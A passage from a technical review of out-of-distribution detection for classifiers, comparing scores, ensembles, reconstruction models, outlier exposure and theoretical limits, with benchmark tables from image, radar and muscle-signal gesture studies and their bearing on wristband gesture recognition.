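| Energy | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 80.2 / **82.9** | 82.6 / 88.1 | **77.0** / 86.4 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / **93.2** | 71.1 / 90.2 |
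| ViM | 75.0 / 81.7 | 78.7 / 91.3 | 72.1 / **92.7** |

*AUROC in percent; the highest value in each comparison is in bold.*

The ranking varies across the six comparisons, and five of the six scores come first in at least one. ViM is best for far classes on ImageNet-1K but last for near classes on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. Many differences between scores are smaller than the difference between near and far classes for a single score.

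These figures all come from tests whose known inputs were ordinary photographs. When the ImageNet-1K test also includes corrupted and restyled images of known classes, which the detector should accept, the average AUROC for near and far classes falls from 80.6% to 66.6% for softmax, from 80.6% to 63.9% for nearest-neighbour distance and from 82.4% to 66.3% for ViM. Unusual images of known classes raise all three scores, and a new wearer's gestures might do the same, but tests on photographs cannot measure how often a wristband would raise false alarms.

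The training recipe also matters. Krumpl and colleagues attributed 34% of the variation in AUROC to the type of unknown image and 21% to the pairing of detector and trained network. The average effects of the detector and of the network were each far smaller than the effect of the pairing. Accuracy was a poor guide to detection. AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard recipe, then declined slightly among more accurate networks. Some recipes that raise accuracy, such as training on blends of two images, narrowed the range of the maximum logit and made its values for known and unknown images overlap more.

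Newer detectors can depend even more heavily on the network. SCALE multiplies the features by a factor before computing the energy. The factor is the exponential of a ratio, the sum of all the features divided by the sum of the largest ones. SCALE's AUROC of 90.4% on ResNet-50 was the highest in Guglielmo and Masana's 2026 comparison, but it fell to 65.2% on ConvNeXt-B. ResNet-50's features are never negative, so the ratio is always at least one. ConvNeXt-B can produce negative features, which may make the ratio very small or negative, and the factor then loses its intended meaning.

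Guglielmo and Masana's alternative keeps the rank order of an input's features but replaces their values with the average sorted values from the training data. It reached 86.6% on ResNet-50 and 84.9% on ConvNeXt-B. SCALE does better on ResNet-50, but a manufacturer that expects to change its network might prefer Guglielmo and Masana's method because its scores vary less between networks.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on four datasets of small images and found some regularity in how the rankings changed. On a convolutional network trained from scratch, energy and maximum logit did best when the unknown classes resembled the known ones. Scores based on the arrangement of the features did better as the resemblance decreased. On a fine-tuned vision transformer, scores that measure residuals or reconstruction errors, including ViM, were often among the best.

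They also tried to predict which scores would suit a new network without showing it any unknown images. Their predictor used eight measurements, such as how tightly the training features cluster around each class average. They trained it on one type of convolutional network and used it to produce a shortlist of scores for another. Using the best score on the shortlist reduced the gap to the best possible choice by 55% to 80%, compared with always using the strongest single score.

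However, the shortlist contained about eight of the 22 scores, and the evaluation counted only the best of them. A maker would still have to choose one. On 47 ImageNet networks, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well, so the method does not yet replace testing on the network the maker plans to ship.

### Ensembles and earlier layers

An ensemble combines several models. Suppose one model assigns a window a 95% probability of being a fist and another assigns it a 95% probability of being a pinch. Averaging their probabilities gives 50% for each gesture, so the unfamiliarity score, one minus the largest average, is 0.5, which is high. Computing each model's score first and then averaging the scores gives only 0.05, which hides the disagreement. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that averaging the separate softmax scores was consistently the worst option in their experiments.

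Their ensemble combines an ordinary image classifier with two classifiers based on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. One CLIP classifier compares the image with the names of the known classes, and the other adds a trained final layer to CLIP's image features. The ensemble averages the three sets of probabilities and uses the entropy of the result, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, as the unfamiliarity score.

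| Models | Textures | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-1K with altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 64.5 |
| Three ResNet-18s | 83.3 | – | – |
| ResNet-18 and both CLIP classifiers | 88.0 | 84.1 | 68.7 |

*AUROC in percent. Altered images belong to known classes, so the detector should accept them.*

On textures, adding models trained on different data helped more than adding copies of the same network. The ensemble also raised classification accuracy on ImageNet-1K from 69.2% to 77.3%. It runs two large networks for each image, which could be too much computation for a small device. With a stronger ordinary classifier, the ensemble reached an AUROC of 84.9% on ImageNet-1K, below the 88.9% that SCALE achieved with that classifier alone. On a wristband, an ensemble might also cause false alarms, because models trained on the same few volunteers could classify a new wearer's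 fist differently.

Earlier layers of a network keep details that the final layers discard. In a 2025 paper, Guglielmo and Masana computed an energy score from every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. The ordinary energy score had an AUROC of 87.6% for near and 91.2% for far unknown classes. The best hidden layer reached 90.3% and 96.0%, but they picked it using knowledge of which test images were unknown, which a deployed device doesn't have. They used the same knowledge to choose the direction of the score, because in some layers unknown images had lower energies than known ones.

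Combining all the layers removes the need to choose one, but none of their three combinations beat the logits on average. The best, which used nearest-neighbour distances between lists of layer energies, reached 85.1% and 89.0%. GRAM, which also uses layers throughout the network, did better in Krumpl and colleagues' experiments, ranking second on average across the 56 networks and depending less than most detectors on the training recipe. Earlier layers therefore contain useful information, but the method of combining it matters.

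Hidden layers also respond more strongly than the logits to altered images of known classes. The best hidden layer had an AUROC of 99.7% for images with random noise, against 84.4% for the logits, and 83.0% against 56.5% for changes in brightness. A similar score might help a gesture band detect a displaced electrode. It might also flag every new wearer, since Meta's gesture network retained more information about the wearer in its earlier layers than in its later ones.

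### Large pretrained vision models

Large models trained on huge image collections detect many unknown classes well. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a pretrained classifier with 305 million parameters. With each threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the best detector missed 1.2% of a set of plant photographs and 16.9% of NINCO, a carefully checked collection of unknown classes.

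Rozumnyi and colleagues then built a harder test from labeling mistakes in ImageNet-1K. Earlier annotators had assigned some images to one of the 1,000 classes although the object belonged to none of them. Rozumnyi and colleagues checked 2,597 doubtful images and kept 655 that they could confidently assign to a class outside the list. More than half of these showed close relatives of a known class, such as a different breed of dog.

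EVA02-L's best detector missed 65.0% of these unknown images. DINOv3-7B, with 6.7 billion parameters, still missed 64.4%, compared with 80.2% for ResNet-50, which has about 26 million. Mahalanobis distance with scaled features performed best for six of the eight classifiers, but usually by a small margin. People had mistaken these images for known classes, which makes them unusually difficult, so the miss rates do not represent everyday use.

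Models that connect images with text offer another approach. They can compare an image with the names of known classes and with a list of other possible names. The image looks unfamiliar if most of its similarity falls on the other names. The choice of list had a large effect on SigLIP2-g, a model of this kind with 1.9 billion parameters:

| Names added to the 1,000 known classes | Unknown images missed |
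|---|---|
| None; best score from the known classes alone | 71.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words unlike the known classes | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of known classes, suggested by a language model | 51.3% |
| The correct names of the unknown classes | 6.0% |

The last row shows that the model's features could distinguish most of these objects from the known classes, but it is not a usable detector because it relies on the correct names, which nobody knows in advance. The main difficulty was producing a good enough list of alternative names. Dictionary words chosen to be unlike any known class helped little, because most test images showed close relatives of known classes.

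### Unknown activities on a smartwatch

A much simpler method did better in an early comparison on wearable sensors, *Out-of-Distribution Detection of Human Activity Recognition with Smartwatch Inertial Sensors* (Boyer, Burns and Whyne, 2021). The researchers built a dataset, SPARS9x, by recording 20 healthy people doing shoulder exercises while wearing a smartwatch. Each person then wore the watch for at least three hours of unrelated activity, which served as the unknown class. The researchers also used two older datasets, SPARS and MHEALTH, and treated a few of the activities in each as unknown.

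One study computed nearest-neighbour distances from simple statistics of the sensor signals, such as the median, the spread and how often the signal crossed its average, and separately from a neural network's features. It compared both methods with softmax and with OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class to the network's output.

| Method | MHEALTH | SPARS | SPARS9x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, simple statistics | **90.5** | 93.4 | **98.2** |
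| Nearest neighbour, network features | 89.1 | **97.8** | 96.7 |
| OpenMax | 79.4 | 87.5 | 92.2 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 73.1 | 84.0 | 77.1 |

*AUROC in percent, with the best network and window length for each method.*

On SPARS9x, the best neural network classified the known exercises with 99.9% accuracy, against 97.8% for a nearest-neighbour classifier using simple statistics. The simple statistics were still better for detecting unknown activities. Boyer and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned features that separated the known exercises but generalised poorly to other movements. This cannot be the whole explanation, because network features were better than the simple statistics on SPARS. Nearest-neighbour distance, however, beat softmax on all three datasets, whichever features it used.

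Several details limit what the study implies for a gesture band. Part of the advantage of simple statistics on SPARS9x came from long windows. Their AUROC rose from 91.8% with two-second windows to 98.2% with ten-second ones, but a band has to respond to a gesture within a fraction of a second. Boyer and colleagues also left out exercises in which the arm pushes without moving, because the classifier confused them too often with everyday activity. They divided the data into five equal parts for testing but do not state that each person's recordings stayed in one part, so the results cannot show how often the detector would flag a new wearer's known exercises as unfamiliar.

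Softmax confidence also proved weak in the later armband study from 2024, where even a very strict threshold let most untrained gestures through. That experiment provides no evidence about nearest-neighbour distance. Its network was trained on data from far more people than the 20 in SPARS9x, so its features might generalise better than those in the smartwatch study. A maker would therefore need to compare such features with simple statistics again on its own data.

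## Modelling normal signals and training on examples of the unknown

An ordinary gesture classifier learns only the features that separate the known gestures, and those features may not distinguish an unknown movement from them. Developers can instead model the normal signals and flag inputs that the model reproduces badly or gives a low probability. They can also train the recogniser on examples of unknown movements.

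### Autoencoders and diffusion models

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the input. Developers train both networks on normal data to make the approximation as close as possible. The difference between an input and its approximation, called the reconstruction error, serves as the unfamiliarity score.

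Suppose two muscle channels always have equal strength in the volunteers' gestures. An autoencoder with a one-number code can store the average and output it for both channels, which reproduces a gesture like (3, 3) exactly. An unknown movement at (4, 0) comes back as (2, 2), with a mean squared error of 4. A buyer's slightly unbalanced fist at (3, 2) comes back as (2.5, 2.5), with an error of 0.25. But an unknown movement at (2, 2) has no error, so the detector misses it. A two-number code would be worse, because the network could copy every input, familiar or not. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes this as a general problem with large codes and flexible networks.

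A variational autoencoder (VAE) produces a mean and a spread for each number in the code, draws a random code from these distributions and decodes it. Its training loss penalizes the distributions for differing from a standard normal distribution, which makes it harder for the network to give every training example its own arbitrary code. The score can be the reconstruction error or an estimate of the input's probability.

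Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, trained a variational autoencoder (VAE) on radar echoes from boat-free sea, so that a large reconstruction error suggests a boat may be present. They chose reconstruction error partly because probabilities are hard to calibrate for high-dimensional signals. The VAE detected more targets than the standard radar detectors at the same false-alarm rate, both in simulation and on real sea recordings.

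A diffusion model is a network trained to estimate the clean original from data to which developers have added random noise of varying strength. To score a new input, they add noise to it, run the network and measure how much the output differs from the original input. A little noise tests fine detail, while a lot forces the network to fill in most of the input from patterns in its training data, so an unfamiliar input tends to come back altered.

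Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) present a method called DISC in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*. DISC compares the noisy and denoised images at many noise levels, using several measures, including pixel differences, local structure and texture. It keeps the measurements from each level instead of adding them up, and an anomaly detector fitted to normal images turns them into a score. On CIFAR-10, DISC reached an average AUROC of 82.6%, compared with 75.3% for plain diffusion reconstruction and 84.2% for Mahalanobis distance. On ImageNet it reached 74.0%, compared with 64.0% for Mahalanobis distance.

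The longer list of measurements can also help identify the cause of an alarm, which would be useful in a wristband that must either ignore a movement or ask for a refit. Jaziri and colleagues trained a small classifier to name which of several unfamiliar image collections an input came from. On ImageNet it was right 62% of the time with DISC's measurements and 34% with a combination of existing scores. On CIFAR-10 the two were almost equal, at about 71%. The classifier needed labelled examples of every kind of shift. DISC also runs the denoising network many times per input, which may be too demanding for a small battery-powered device.

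### MCROOD: people and household objects on radar

Short-range radar provides a detailed example of reconstruction error in a working sensor. Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach (2023), in *MCROOD*, built a detector that accepts a person sitting, standing or walking and flags other moving things, such as fans, curtains and robot vacuum cleaners. It works as follows:

1. Every 50 milliseconds, a 60 GHz radar sends 64 short frequency sweeps. A Fourier transform within each sweep gives the distance of whatever reflected it.
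2. A filter removes reflections from objects that are not moving. A second Fourier transform, across the sweeps, gives speed. The result is a range-Doppler image, which shows the strength of the reflection at each distance and speed.
3. The software adds together 50 consecutive images, covering 2.5 seconds, to bring out small movements such as breathing.
4. One encoder compresses the summed image. Three decoders, each trained on one activity, reconstruct it separately.
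5. The software compares each reconstruction error with that decoder's own threshold. It flags the image only if all three errors are too high.

| | Sitting | Standing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCROOD, AUROC | 97.45 | 92.13 | 96.58 |
| Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-50, AUROC | 97.18 | 90.35 | 82.81 |
| Maximum softmax probability on a ResNet-50, AUROC | 47.31 | 40.67 | 95.42 |
| MCROOD on single images, AUROC | 12.69 | 20.73 | 89.43 |
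| MCROOD, unfamiliar images accepted when 95% of familiar ones are | 12.93 | 50.94 | 13.91 |
| MCROOD, unfamiliar images accepted when 80% of familiar ones are | 0.35 | 9.90 | 5.24 |

*All figures in percent.*

The AUROCs look better than the miss rates. A threshold that accepts 95% of standing people also accepts about half of the unfamiliar images. The combined rule makes this worse, because the detector accepts an object if any one decoder reproduces it well enough. If each column describes one decoder's errors, the combined miss rate is between 51% and 78% with all thresholds at the 95% setting. At the 80% setting it falls to between 10% and 15%, but the detector may then flag up to a fifth of the images of people as unfamiliar.

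Adding up the images mattered more than the choice of detector. Without it, the AUROCs for sitting and standing fell far below 50%, meaning household objects usually had smaller errors than people. The AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance fell similarly. Kahya and colleagues appear to have used the same trained models for this comparison, so part of the drop may come from giving the models single images after training them on summed images.

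The recordings came from four people in 16 rooms, six of which appeared only in the test. The separate rooms matter because radar models can learn the room instead of the activity, as the same group warned in *Reconstruction-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Short-Range FMCW Radar* (Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach, 2023). But the study reports no held-out users. The unfamiliar test images also cover only about 13 minutes of radar data, and neighbouring sums share 49 of their 50 images, so they provide much less independent evidence than the count of 16,050 suggests.

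### HOOD and later radar systems

MCROOD tended to flag a person who shared the room with a fan, because the fan's reflections dominated the image. *HOOD* (Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach, 2023) addresses this by counting a person with a moving object as normal. Its training data includes people alone and people with fans, lamps or a toy robot, but never the objects alone.

HOOD uses two kinds of range-Doppler image, one for larger movements and one for very small ones, with an encoder for each. Each image type also has two decoders, one for people standing and one for people sitting or lying down. For each of these two posture groups, the software adds the errors from both image types, and it reports an empty room only if both totals exceed their thresholds. It sums 200 images, or ten seconds of data, to detect people holding their breath.

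HOOD's AUROC was 95.71% for standing people and 93.02% for people sitting or lying down. With thresholds set to accept 95% of each group, it wrongly accepted 23.67% and 34.46% of the images without people, respectively. The test took place in 14 new rooms and included objects absent from training, such as a boiling kettle and swinging laundry. The software processed an image in 260 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a small, cheap computer. A ten-second window is short enough for controlling lights but too long for a gesture interface.

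The same group has since applied reconstruction error to radar images of faces to reject strangers. In *FARE*, Kahya, Sivrikaya and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on five people's faces, froze it and attached small autoencoders to its layers. The autoencoders' combined error separated eleven unknown people from the five known ones with an AUROC of 96.91%, compared with 89.83% for those on the first layer alone. *FOODER* (Kahya, Yavuz and colleagues, 2025), which accepts a single enrolled person, reached 94.13%.

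A reconstruction model trained on a few people can therefore respond strongly to who is in front of the sensor. This is useful for unlocking a television, but it could make a gesture recognition system reject a new buyer's gestures. Face recordings made 25 cm from a radar may carry more information about identity than hand gestures do, so the size of the problem would have to be measured on gestures.

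### Why unfamiliar inputs can have high likelihood

Some generative models assign a probability density, or likelihood, to each input. A normalising flow, for example, calculates it exactly by converting the input into simple random noise through reversible steps. Low likelihood is an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. This happened with flows, VAEs and PixelCNNs (which predict an image one pixel at a time).

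Even a perfect model can rank inputs this way. Take a signal of 100 independent values, each with a standard normal distribution. Its log-likelihood is

log p(x) = −50 log(2π) − r²/2

where r² is the sum of the squared values. Real signals have an r² of about 100, and nearly always between 70 and 130. A signal of 100 zeros has an r² of 0, so its density is e⁵⁰ times that of a typical signal, although the distribution would practically never produce it. On a wristband, a window in which every channel stayed at its average could look more likely than any real gesture.

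Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore test whether the likelihood is typical instead of whether it is high. The score is the distance between −log p(x) and its average value for normal data. In the example, the all-zero signal scores 50, while about 95% of real signals score below 14. The test detected several of the difficult image collections, but it can miss clearly abnormal signals. A signal with one value of 10 and 99 zeros, meaning a large spike on one channel and silence on all the others, also has an r² of 100, so it gets a perfect score of 0 and would pass.

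*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) traces the failure to simple inputs, which tend to receive high likelihoods whatever the training data. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) likewise reports that the effect is strongest when the training data is more complex than the unfamiliar data. The 2019 correction subtracts an estimate of complexity, such as the input's size after ordinary file compression:

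S(x) = −log p(x) − L(x)

Suppose a familiar window takes 200 bits to encode under the model and 260 under the compressor, while a smooth unfamiliar window takes 150 and 120. By likelihood alone, the unfamiliar window looks more normal. Subtracting the compressor's bits from the model's gives −60 for the familiar window and 30 for the unfamiliar one, so the unfamiliar window correctly gets the higher anomaly score.

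More recent work changes the input to the model. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) calculated a diffusion model's likelihood from the features of a pretrained encoder instead of from pixels, and matched the best existing detectors. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) compares each image with stored normal examples and distorts it more if it resembles them less, which lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar images. The method still worked when the flow model received meaningless noise instead of the image. This suggests that much of the method's performance came from the comparison with stored examples, in which case a nearest-neighbour score might perform nearly as well.

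Better modelling of normal data does not guarantee better detection, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* shows with one-dimensional data. In its example, normal values have a mean of 0, unfamiliar ones have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A model with the correct mean of 0 gives an AUROC of 85.5%, because it scores −2 and 2 as equally unusual. A model wrongly centred on −3 fits the normal data badly but gives 92.1%, because its centre happens to be shifted away from the unfamiliar values. Choosing that shift deliberately would require some knowledge of the unfamiliar data.

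### Background classes and outlier exposure

The simplest way to use such knowledge is to add a background class, labelled "none of these", containing examples of other movements. Meta's gesture model learned from such examples to ignore finger snaps and typing. Several radar systems have similar classes for waving curtains or empty rooms. In *HAROOD*, Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach (2023) argue that these systems resist only the disturbances they were trained on.

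Outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains the network to give equal probabilities to all known classes whenever it receives an outlier, so it needs no extra class. For a band that recognises five gestures, the target for typing would be 20% for each gesture. Softmax confidence should then be low for typing and, developers hope, for other unknown movements too.

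HAROOD combines this idea with an autoencoder for the same three activities as MCROOD. In the first three of its six training rounds, it also receives recordings of a table fan and a toy car, and the loss pushes their latent codes away from those of people. The outlier recordings contain 6,234 images, compared with more than 227,000 images of people in the main training set.

| AUROC, percent | Sitting | Standing | Walking |
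|---|---|---|---|
| HAROOD | 93.57 | 95.43 | 96.13 |
| Outlier exposure on a ResNet-34 | 41.90 | 62.43 | 81.32 |
| Maximum softmax probability on a ResNet-34 | 67.22 | 19.74 | 45.56 |

The test included many other objects, such as vacuum cleaners, blinds and running water. Ordinary outlier exposure improved detection for standing and walking but worsened it for sitting. HAROOD did much better, but Kahya and colleagues do not report results for a version trained without the fan and the car, or separate results for objects absent from training. The autoencoder could therefore account for most of HAROOD's success.

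### Generated gestures

Collecting outliers takes effort, so some researchers generate extra training data. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random numbers into artificial examples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Each network's training pushes the other to improve.

In *Improving Novelty Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks on Hand Gesture Data*, Simão, Neto and Gibaru (2023) used a discriminator that also classifies the gesture, and rejected inputs whose largest class probability fell below a threshold. They tested it on a dataset of 24 hand poses recorded with a data glove, leaving five poses out of training, and on a dataset of eight gestures recorded with 16 channels of muscle signals, leaving out one gesture.

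They also softened the labels. For an example of a fist, they set the target for "fist" to a random value between, say, 90% and 100%, instead of always using 100%, and divided the rest among the other gestures. This discourages the network from giving nearly every input an extreme probability, which can make it easier to separate known gestures from unknown inputs with a threshold.

| Training method | Untrained glove poses rejected | Untrained muscle gesture rejected |
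|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 31.2% | 5.5% |
| Softened labels | 83.0% | 70.0% |
| Softened labels with a GAN | 90.2% | 94.5% |
| GAN discriminator retrained on real and generated examples | 83.2% | 72.7% |

*Thresholds set so that accuracy on trained gestures is about 90% for the glove and 95.5% for muscle signals.*

The best muscle result is 95.4% in the paper's abstract but 94.5% in its results table. In both datasets, the threshold lowered accuracy on trained gestures by about five percentage points.

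Softened labels, which require no generator, produced most of the improvement. The generated examples are not really outliers, because training rewards the generator for output that the discriminator classifies as real and as the requested known gesture. The generator therefore learns to imitate known gestures such as fists and pinches rather than unknown movements such as reaching for a cup. The GAN may help by supplying more varied examples near the known gestures, each with a softened label.

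The muscle result comes from a single untrained gesture. Simão and colleagues chose it because it was not easy to separate from the others, which makes the test harder, but another gesture could give a very different figure. They also tuned the thresholds on the test data and do not report testing on people whose data was left out of training. A manufacturer has to set the thresholds before it has data from its customers, and would probably see a larger loss on known gestures.

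### Leaving room for unknown gestures

An ordinary softmax classifier divides the whole feature space among the known gestures, so it assigns even a point far from all the training data to one of them. Prototype learning gives each gesture a learned reference point and pulls its examples towards that point. The known gestures then occupy compact regions, leaving the space between them for unknown gestures.

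Liu, Han and colleagues (2023) applied this to muscle signals in *Towards Open-set Gesture Recognition via Feature Activation Enhancement and Orthogonal Prototype Learning*, using two encoders, each with its own prototypes. A known fist should match the fist prototype in both, but an unknown movement may match the fist prototype in one and the pinch prototype in the other. For example, if a fist scores 5 for "fist" and 1 for "pinch" in both encoders, its highest total is 10. An unknown movement that scores 5 and 1 in one encoder but 1 and 5 in the other totals only 6 for each gesture, so a threshold of 8 rejects it. The actual score also multiplies each match by the overall strength of the features, which is usually lower for unknown gestures.

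| Dataset | Known gestures | All gestures | Softmax | Prototypes, one encoder | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioPat DB2 | 10 | 26 | 85.2 | 87.2 | 91.3 |
| NinaPro DB2 | 15 | 49 | 81.7 | 87.3 | 92.5 |
| NinaPro DB4 | 15 | 52 | 83.9 | 85.8 | 94.0 |
| NinaPro DB7 | 15 | 40 | 81.8 | 87.0 | 92.3 |

*The last three columns give AUROC in percent.*

The tests cover far more unknown gestures than the GAN study, and the method beat all eight alternatives on every dataset. Adding the second encoder raised AUROC by 1.8 to 3.8 points. Forcing the two sets of prototypes to differ added less than one further point, so much of the benefit may come from combining two networks.

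The method was also more than 98% accurate on known gestures in all four datasets. Odeyemi and Zhang's encoder did far worse on unseen people in NinaPro DB2, though it had more gestures to distinguish, which suggests that Liu and colleagues trained and tested on the same people. Compact regions can therefore separate unknown gestures from known ones, but a new wearer's fist might also land between the prototypes, where unknown gestures fall.

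### Do the training examples resemble real use?

Methods that train on outliers work only if those outliers are realistic, according to *Machine Learning*. The evidence from gestures and radar is weaker than it first appears. Liu and colleagues trained with one of the unknown gestures as a background class. Adding it to the single-encoder version raised AUROC by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. Training on one gesture evidently does little to help detect two or three dozen others, although the experiment does not show how much ten would help.

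A direct test would vary how closely the test activities resemble the training outliers. A maker could train one recogniser with typing and finger snaps as outliers and another with no outliers, then compare them separately on more typing, other finger movements, and activities such as cooking. If training on outliers helped only with typing, the recogniser would merely have learned one more class. None of these gesture or radar studies reports such a comparison. Their AUROCs also don't measure how many false activations a wearer would get per hour of ordinary life.

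Simulation could widen the range of outliers used in training. *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification* (2026) uses physical properties of drones to control its generator, so that mechanically different unknown drones form separate groups. A wristband maker might simulate a displaced band by shifting the recorded channels, then train the device to prompt the user to refit it when it detects that pattern.

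Outliers can also be too close to legitimate use. The recordings for XentricAI, a radar gesture system with user-specific thresholds, include 24,000 "anomalous" gestures from eight people performing known gestures unusually fast, unusually slowly or mainly with the wrist. *Complying with the EU AI Act* (2025), which describes the data, notes that speed can depend on familiarity with the system and on physical ability. A recogniser trained with the slow gestures as outliers would learn to ignore beginners and people with limited movement, even when their gestures were correct.

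## Why no score detects every unfamiliar input

Each score described so far detects some unfamiliar inputs well and others poorly. Yucen Li, Daohan Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better formulas cannot fix this, because the scores measure the wrong thing.

A feature-based score, such as Mahalanobis distance, measures whether an input's features are unusual. A score based on logits measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose. Neither gives the probability that the input came from a different distribution, which by Bayes' rule is

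P(unfamiliar | x) = π q(x) / [π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x)]

where p is the density of familiar inputs, q is the density of unfamiliar ones and π is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. Training data from known classes carry information about p only. Even a perfect generative model of p would leave q and π unknown.

### Unusual features and uncertain labels

Yucen Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats'. As a result, Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. A wristband trained only on a fist and an open hand could fail in the same way. If overall muscle activity were enough to tell the two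 apart, a firm pointing gesture might produce the same features as a fist.

Uncertainty about the label is not a reliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. Some familiar inputs are ambiguous, such as ImageNet photographs that show several objects. When these were the known images, logit-based scores separated them from the unknown classes of ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Networks also give some unfamiliar inputs confident labels. Scores did no better than chance at detecting pictures of striped textures, and a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. Across 14 networks and three collections of unknown images, softmax scores missed an average of 66.5% of the unknown images when thresholds were set to accept 95% of known ones.

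### The best features depend on the unknown inputs

Yucen Li and colleagues built an "oracle" for each of four ImageNet networks to find out how much of the error comes from the features themselves. Each oracle is a linear classifier trained on the features of both known and unknown images, though a deployed detector would not have the unknown images to train on. On the harder collections, the oracles still made errors on images held back from training. Li and colleagues call this remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.

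Mahalanobis distance did worse than the oracle, largely because it also counts differences in directions that are irrelevant to the unknown images. The researchers found the main directions of variation in the known and unknown features together and kept the best 32, 64, 128 or 256. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped one vision transformer detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals. A developer who does not know what the unfamiliar inputs will be cannot choose the right directions.

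Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, studied detectors fitted to examples of unfamiliar inputs. To measure how much the choice of examples matters, they tested each detector on new images from a collection used in fitting, and then on images from a collection left out of it.

| Detector | ImageNet, same collection | ImageNet, new collection | CIFAR-100, same collection | CIFAR-100, new collection |
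|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting to unknown images | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| Linear, 13 summary measurements | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| Linear, all features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

*AUROC in percent, averaged over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures.*

The detector that used all the features had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Some of what it learned carried over on ImageNet, where it still beat the unfitted score by 2.5 points on a new dataset, but on CIFAR-100 it did 6.1 points worse than the unfitted score. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset, which is common practice, caused no such loss.

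A bad result can also come from a faulty test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 32.6% when scanned memos served as the unknown class. The classifier had been trained on memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

In 19 correctly built tests, oracles (classifiers trained on examples of the unknown inputs) reached AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and all detectors without such examples still scored lower. In the hardest case, newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the detectors reached 51% to 60% and the oracle reached 88%.

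### Larger models, ensembles and outlier exposure

Yucen Li and colleagues also tested several common remedies and found that larger models helped. Softmax missed 77% of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-50 and 56% with the largest DINOv2 model, which Meta trained on a huge image collection. Even with the larger model's features, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect, and the best ordinary detector did worse. Part of the benefit of large-scale training may come from having seen the "unknown" classes before, since AUROC jumped for networks first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images.

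Ensemble methods are based on the idea that models which agree on the training data will disagree on unfamiliar inputs. But as the training data grow, the plausible models become more alike and disagree less, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In an experiment with three known classes, an approximation to averaging over all plausible final layers got worse at detection as the training set grew, and its performance approached that of a single model. Disagreement therefore does not measure unfamiliarity, though ensembles can still help in practice, as adding CLIP classifiers to a ResNet-18 did.

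Outlier exposure made a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 better at detecting most unknown classes, but not handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of the known classes that came from other sources or had been altered. This drop matters for wristband makers because a new wearer's fist is also a known class with an altered signal.

Adding a background class worked only for unknown inputs that resembled the examples in that class. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the background class. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. The gesture and radar studies did not compare these two kinds of unknown input.

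### What it means for detection to be learnable

Unlike experiments, a mathematical proof can rule out a better method that nobody has tried, provided it defines exactly what the method has to achieve.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, consider an algorithm that receives n training examples, all from known classes, and returns a rule. The rule gives each new input a known label or marks it as unknown. Its risk R is its average loss on a mixture of known and unknown inputs, and R* is the lowest risk that any permitted rule could achieve on that mixture. Detection is learnable for a set of possible situations if some algorithm satisfies

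average of R − R* ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) falls to zero as n grows

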